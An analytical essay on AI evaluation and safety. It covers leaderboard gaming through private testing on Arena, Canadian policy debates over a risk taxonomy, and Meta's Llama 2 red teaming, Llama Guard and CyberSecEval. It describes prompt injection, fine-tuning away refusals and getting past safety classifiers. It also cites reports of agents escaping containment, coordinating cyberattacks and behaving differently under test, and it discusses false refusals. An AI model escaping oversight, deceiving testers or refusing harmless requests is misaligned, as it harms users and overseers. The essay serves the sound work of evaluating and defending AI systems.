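Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model to the leaderboard twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. Under the leaderboard's scoring formula, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes, and the difference was well within the margin of error. Yet four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

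It is less certain how much testing 27 versions helped Meta. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and they can't both be right for the same simulation. It also can't show how much of Meta's score came from luck, because the scores from private testing were not public.

Private testing also gives developers more of the users' prompts. The team estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When the team raised the share of this data in a training mix from nothing to 70%, the win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little, so a developer could climb the leaderboard without making a model much better at anything else.

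Cohere had a stake in the findings because it competes with the companies the study criticises. The work also began after Cohere staff noticed that one of their open-weight models was appearing in relatively few comparisons. The study disclosed both facts. LMArena denied that it was unfair, saying that letting one developer submit more models did not wrong another, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use.

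LMArena is right that private testing can be useful, and "The Leaderboard Illusion" agrees. Picking the best of several versions is also a normal part of development. But publishing the same score that the developer used to pick the winner introduces bias. Scoring the chosen version only on new votes would remove that bias. "The Leaderboard Illusion" proposes publishing every score and allowing perhaps three private versions at a time, which would at least let readers see the bias. Pineau's 2017 work on reinforcement learning found a similar problem among researchers who reported only their best runs.

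She told Pioneers of AI that Cohere uses some older tests to check that a new model has not got worse, and harder ones, including tasks from its customers, to guide improvements. It also asks people to compare models directly. For customer tasks, she looks for a clear definition of when a job is done and done well, though she warned against training too narrowly for them. These tasks are closer to real use than a public leaderboard, but outsiders can't easily check a score on a customer's private data.

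### A taxonomy of risks

Public authorities could reduce this freedom by deciding what developers should test and how they should report it. Pineau suggested something like this in late 2025 as one of 28 members of Canada's AI Strategy Task Force. According to *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026), she proposed a "taxonomy of risks" that would focus on visible, measurable risks that cause material harm. Her categories included physical hazards, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and non-physical ones, such as defamation or intellectual property violations. The government could then issue guidelines on how developers and users should evaluate and report these risks.

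Pineau preferred using existing laws to passing a new general one, with a central unit to coordinate policy and help departments write rules for the sectors they oversee. She may have wanted this because the harm from a fairness gap depends on how the software is used. If a photo app fails to recognise a male nurse, the harm is trivial, but the same weakness in software that screens job applicants could keep someone from getting a job. A regulator who knows the sector is better placed to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

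Existing laws don't fully replace testing rules, though, because someone can usually sue for defamation only after a system has defamed them. Unless Pineau's guidelines or the sector rules were compulsory, a company could still release a model without running the relevant test.

Pineau also wanted visible safety work for a practical reason. She warned that without public trust "we will face a backlash" and many investments in AI would be lost, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*.

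### Hypothetical scenarios and agents

In May 2026 Pineau complained that some people had "made people scared of AI as opposed to really understanding the real risks". The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* reports that she listed workforce disruption, data privacy and infrastructure security as real risks, and thought time spent imagining catastrophes would be better spent on tangible problems. The banks, hospitals and governments that buy Cohere's products are also concerned about these risks.

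Pineau takes seriously the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In November 2025 she discussed agents that impersonate someone they do not legitimately represent, for instance to get into a bank's systems. She called for standards and rigorous tests, according to Briefly's *Cohere's chief AI officer says AI agents come with a big security risk*. A few months later she told Pioneers of AI about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads to make it act maliciously.

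In that interview, Pineau said developers build an agent as if it will act alone in a world that stays the same, but agents now negotiate with one another and try to hand off their work. She compared this to self-driving cars, where the hard problem turned out to be a car park full of Waymo taxis circling because none could get out, after people had worried for years about whom a car should choose to hit. Testing each agent separately would miss this kind of fault.

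The main objection to her taxonomy is that some of the most severe risks may be hard to measure before they happen, so a list of measurable harms could leave them out. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes how, in 2026, AI agents under test escaped their containment and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. A year earlier, many people would have called that scenario hypothetical.

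The best reply is that severe risks often have smaller, measurable signs. Aviation regulators, for example, count engine failures and near misses as well as crashes. A developer can likewise count how often an agent tries to leave its test environment, hides what it is doing or recruits other agents. The 2026 incidents give testers specific behaviours to look for, and studying groups of agents, as Pineau has called for, would help.

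That reply works only if her taxonomy includes near misses and dangerous abilities as well as harm that has already occurred. It is also weaker for failures with no recognisable warning signs and for models that behave differently when tested. The Logic reports that Pineau and Bengio are both on Canada's Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which Bengio chairs, so they will have a chance to debate this directly.

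### Members who wanted binding rules

Several task force members wanted the government to go further than Pineau did. Two of them, Mary Wells and Taylor Owen, shared her assignment, safe AI and public trust, according to the federal innovation department's *AI Strategy Task Force*.

Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wanted "red lines" for uses whose risks are too severe or too poorly understood. Red lines deal with the measurement problem more directly than Pineau's taxonomy, because a regulator can forbid a use without first estimating the harm. Osman (2026), in *Members of AI task force call for safety regulations*, reports that Wells also thought people under 18 should not be allowed to use AI companions. Owen (2026), in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, proposed bringing AI platforms under amended online harms and privacy laws. He wanted a digital safety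 commission with the power to audit algorithms and impose penalties.

Doyin Adeyemi, a law and management student at the University of Toronto, called for bans on real-time biometric surveillance and on systems that judge guilt. Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's signals intelligence agency, wanted firms with large or widely used models to commission independent assessments and report serious incidents and near misses. Her proposal would complement Pineau's by supplying the data needed for a taxonomy of measurable risks.

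Others wanted less regulation than Pineau. Hemmadi reports that Daniel Debow, chair of the advocacy group Build Canada, also favoured existing laws but warned that new rules could "stifle AI adoption". This disagreement is hard to see in the government's account. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* lists "strong oversight" and enforcement of compliance among the consultation's key themes on safe AI. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the government's summary with the experts' reports and found that the summary presented trust as a settled objective, though the experts disagreed about how far and how soon to regulate. The government used AI to help write the summary, and Cohere's Command A was one of the models it used to process the consultation's submissions.

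## Use guides and safety tools released with Llama

A company that runs its own chatbot can train the model, filter its answers and handle complaints itself. With an open-weight release, the developer chooses the training data and tests the model, but whoever downloads it decides what the product is for, whether to filter its answers and who may use it. A model that handles medical questions well enough in a general test could still be dangerous in a pharmacy's app, and usually only the app's maker can test it there.

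In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, its first Llama model for commercial use. It tested the model, wrote legal terms for users and published advice for companies building on it. In December it added free safety tools.

### Safety testing before the Llama 2 release

Llama 2 came as base models, which had only been through pre-training, and chat models, which Meta had fine-tuned to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that they chose not to filter toxic text out of the training data because heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people, and a model trained on hate speech is easier to turn into a hate speech detector. The drawback was more toxic output from the base models. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language about different groups, 24.6% of the largest base model's output was toxic, compared with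 21.8% for the largest model of the previous generation. After safety training, the figure for the chat version was 0.01%.

More than 350 people took part in red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They found, for instance, that early versions sometimes called a request inappropriate and then fulfilled it. Meta tracked progress by counting how many successful attacks one tester could write in an hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. That is a real improvement, but someone with a private copy of the model can keep trying for as long as they like.

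Meta then tried about 2,000 adversarial prompts on its chat models and several competitors. Three reviewers rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it was unsafe. Llama 2's rate of unsafe answers was similar to or lower than those of ChatGPT and the open models in the comparison. Llama 2 did relatively badly on unqualified advice, sometimes because it left out a disclaimer. Meta wrote the prompts around the same risk categories it used in safety training, which probably helped its own models. Touvron and colleagues warn readers to interpret the results carefully.

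They also found that more safety training led to more false refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request. This happened on about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but much more often on 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The acceptable rate of false refusals depends on a product's users, so Meta could not set one rate for everyone.

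### Binding terms and advice

Anyone who uses Llama 2 has to accept Meta's licence, which includes the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. Under this policy, users agree not to use the model, or let others use it, for purposes such as terrorism, violence or the exploitation of children. A company that builds a chatbot on Llama 2 is therefore responsible to Meta for how its customers use it. Meta supplies the model "as is" and leaves the risk with the user.

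Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* gives developers non-binding advice on building a product, starting with the choice of a use case. A company following it to build a homework helper for teenagers would first decide which subjects and ages to cover. It would then write a content policy, which might allow questions about a massacre in a history lesson and set out what happens when a student mentions self-harm. Next it would collect examples of good answers and fine-tune the model on them, perhaps with ratings from people or another AI system. It would filter both what students type and what the model replies. Finally, it would tell students how the helper works and give them a way to report bad answers.

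In a later edition, Meta added a section on the trade-off between safety training and helpfulness, the problem behind the false refusals.

*Responsible Use*, an analysis by the American think tank New America, called the guide a good discussion but "somewhat frustratingly inspecific", and suggested adding hypothetical products. It also pointed out that Meta was trusting developers a great deal, and that even well-meaning ones might struggle. This criticism is fair, because the binding terms deal mostly with what people do with Llama and very little with how carefully they build on it. A company could ignore the whole guide, release its homework helper untested and still comply with the licence, provided nobody used the product for something forbidden.

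### Purple Llama

On 7 December 2023 Meta launched Purple Llama, a collection of safety tests and tools that anyone could use, including in commercial products. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and a purple team does both. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) argues that reducing the risks of generative AI requires both attacking and defending. The reasoning is sound, because developers need tests to find a model's failures, including those a filter misses, and tools to fix them. The first release included CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests for the attacking side, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier for the defending side.

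The documents released with Meta's Purple Llama record no contribution from Pineau. The announcement does not mention her. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the classifier, lists eleven authors from Meta's generative AI team and thanks a long list of colleagues and six executive sponsors, but Pineau is not among them. The project does fit her view that outsiders should be able to inspect and improve safety work, since anyone can rerun the tests or retrain the classifier. It also provides a filter, which her argument for scrutiny leaves out. Outside researchers may find and report a fault, but a filter can block a harmful answer before the user sees it.

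In *8th December 2023*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) was disappointed that the release materials mentioned prompt injection only once, in the use guide, and wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. A developer who follows that description might check only the user's messages and miss instructions hidden in a web page or an email.

### How Llama Guard labels a conversation

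Meta made Llama Guard from the smallest Llama 2 model, so that it would be cheap to run beside a larger one. A product can use it twice in each exchange, to check the user's message before the main model receives it and the reply before the user does. Each time, Llama Guard receives four pieces of text:

1. a written policy, with numbered categories and a description of what each one allows and forbids
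2. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
3. the conversation
4. the format for the answer.

Meta's own policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the categories the text violates.

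In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The user's message should be labeled "safe", because there is nothing wrong with the question, while the assistant's reply should be labeled "unsafe", followed by O3, the code for criminal planning in that example. A product could then hide the reply without treating the user as a criminal. Inan and colleagues say the moderation tools available at the time did not make this distinction.

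Because the policy is part of the input, a company can change it without retraining the model. To make Llama Guard follow whichever policy it receives, the team altered some of its training examples. In each one, they removed the violated categories from the policy and changed the label to "safe". If a company's policy left out criminal planning, Llama Guard should label the tiger reply safe.

### Scores and thresholds

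A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token of its answer serves as a risk score between 0 and 1. The product flags any message whose score reaches a chosen threshold. If the tiger reply scored 0.7 (an invented figure), a product with a threshold of 0.5 would block it and one with a threshold of 0.8 would let it through. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

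Recall, the measure used in FACET, falls when the filter misses harmful messages. Precision falls when it raises false alarms:

precision = unsafe messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged

On Meta's test prompts, with a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard had a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 86.4%. It missed about one in seven unsafe prompts, and about one in eight of the prompts it flagged were safe.

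Almost half the prompts in Meta's dataset were unsafe. Most products would receive a smaller share, so they would see more false alarms for each unsafe prompt caught. The published figures imply that Llama Guard flagged about 11% of the safe prompts. If a product received 10,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe, the filter would catch 86 of the unsafe ones and raise nearly 1,100 false alarms at the same rates. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because the safe prompts in Meta's data came from people trying to provoke a chatbot, and everyday questions look less suspicious. Still, a company that kept the 0.5 threshold without testing it on its own traffic could annoy a lot of customers.

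### Training data and results

The team took opening prompts from a dataset Anthropic had published and had an internal Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some not. Meta's in-house red team labelled the resulting 13,997 pairs, three-quarters of which went into training. Some categories are very small, with only 89 prompts about self-harm compared with 3,915 about criminal planning, so the reported recall of 88.5% for self-harm was measured on roughly two dozen test prompts.

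The team compared filters without picking one threshold by using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
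| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard had an advantage on Meta's data because it was trained on examples labelled by the same people under the same policy. OpenAI's tool had a similar advantage on OpenAI's dataset and scored highest there by a small margin. ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, is probably the fairest comparison, since none of the three tools was trained on it. Llama Guard scored highest on ToxicChat, as it did on Meta's data, but a filter with a score of 0.626 will either miss many toxic messages or raise many false alarms.

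Adapting the policy improved Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's set. When the team added two to four examples per category to the input, the score rose to 0.872, above that of OpenAI's own tool.

All the fine-tuning data was in English, so Inan and colleagues do not guarantee good results in other languages. They add that Llama Guard is itself a language model, so text written to manipulate a chatbot may also manipulate the filter.

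### What CyberSecEval found

In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) tested Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI's models. They measured how often the models used insecure practices when asked to complete a piece of code or write a simple program, and how often the models complied with 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks.

Models suggested vulnerable code 30% of the time on average, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s Purple Llama wants to test safety risks in AI models* (2023). More capable models did so more often, which the review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) singles out as the main finding. Many coding benchmarks check only whether a program works, so a company that picks the model with the best score may also get more security holes.

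The compliance results are harder to use because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, though it would be useless to security staff who ask similar questions for good reasons. Meta extended the tests in two more papers by August 2024, and according to the review, they are the longest-running suite of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models.

### Newer tools and closed models

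Meta has kept its tools fairly current. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, checks images as well as text. LlamaFirewall, released the same month, is a set of checks for AI agents. One detects prompt injection, another checks whether the agent's reasoning still matches the user's request, and a third scans the code the agent writes for security faults. LlamaFirewall addressed much of Willison's complaint, 16 months after he made it. Meta also updated its use guide for Llama 4, with advice on building agents.

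Meta's policy on releasing models has changed more. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer, under a licence that Chan (2026) described as permissive in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. The next month Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. In October Meta introduced its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and offered them only through its own services.

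Three days later Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treated this as a change of direction, but the change was partial. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta therefore still releases strong models openly, but generally not its leading ones. Pineau had described a similar split in 2024, between Meta's research models and those in its products.

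Meta's public argument for openness has also moved away from Pineau's. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg bases the case on individual empowerment, with "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Pineau wants models open so that researchers can inspect them, and a company can act on that by releasing a model somewhat behind its best, since researchers will still learn from it. Zuckerberg's argument is harder to reconcile with keeping Muse Wonder closed, because the company with the strongest model keeps the advantage.

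Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and said the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own risk framework. Meta released the weights before the full evaluation report. The announcement does not mention Llama Guard, but a menu on Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page for developers still lists the Llama protection tools along with Muse Glimmer.

### Removing the safeguards

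Llama Guard is a separate program, so someone who runs a Llama model on their own machine can leave it out. They can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. With Llama 2 they didn't need to, because Meta had published the base models without the safety training. The licence forbids harmful uses, but Meta cannot see what happens on a private computer. Using a filter doesn't guarantee safety either, since researchers have repeatedly found ways to get harmful text past safety classifiers.

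Meta argues in its defence that many developers want safeguards and would struggle to build them alone. This is plausible, because few start-ups can pay security experts to label 14,000 exchanges, and a company that adopts Llama Guard needs less data of its own. When Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all the data. Llama Guard can also check the output of other companies' models.

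The objection and the defence concern different people. Free tools help developers who are careful but short of money or experience, and they protect those developers' customers from insults, bad advice and accidents. They do almost nothing about a person who downloads a model to cause harm. A company deciding whether to publish weights should therefore test what the model can do with no filter and after a determined attempt to train away its refusals. Meta reported "strong safeguards" in Muse Spark Open, but in its announcement it did not mention an attempt to remove them. It did explain there how to fine-tune the model and run it on two desktop computers.

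Many people will use a model that large through a hosting company, which can filter every customer's traffic by default. Default filtering would protect users of products whose developers never read the guide, though it would not stop a determined attacker with the hardware to run the model. It would also make the benefit of shared tools easier to measure. When Meta launched Purple Llama, it reported more than 100 million downloads of Llama models but did not estimate how many of the products built on them had a filter.
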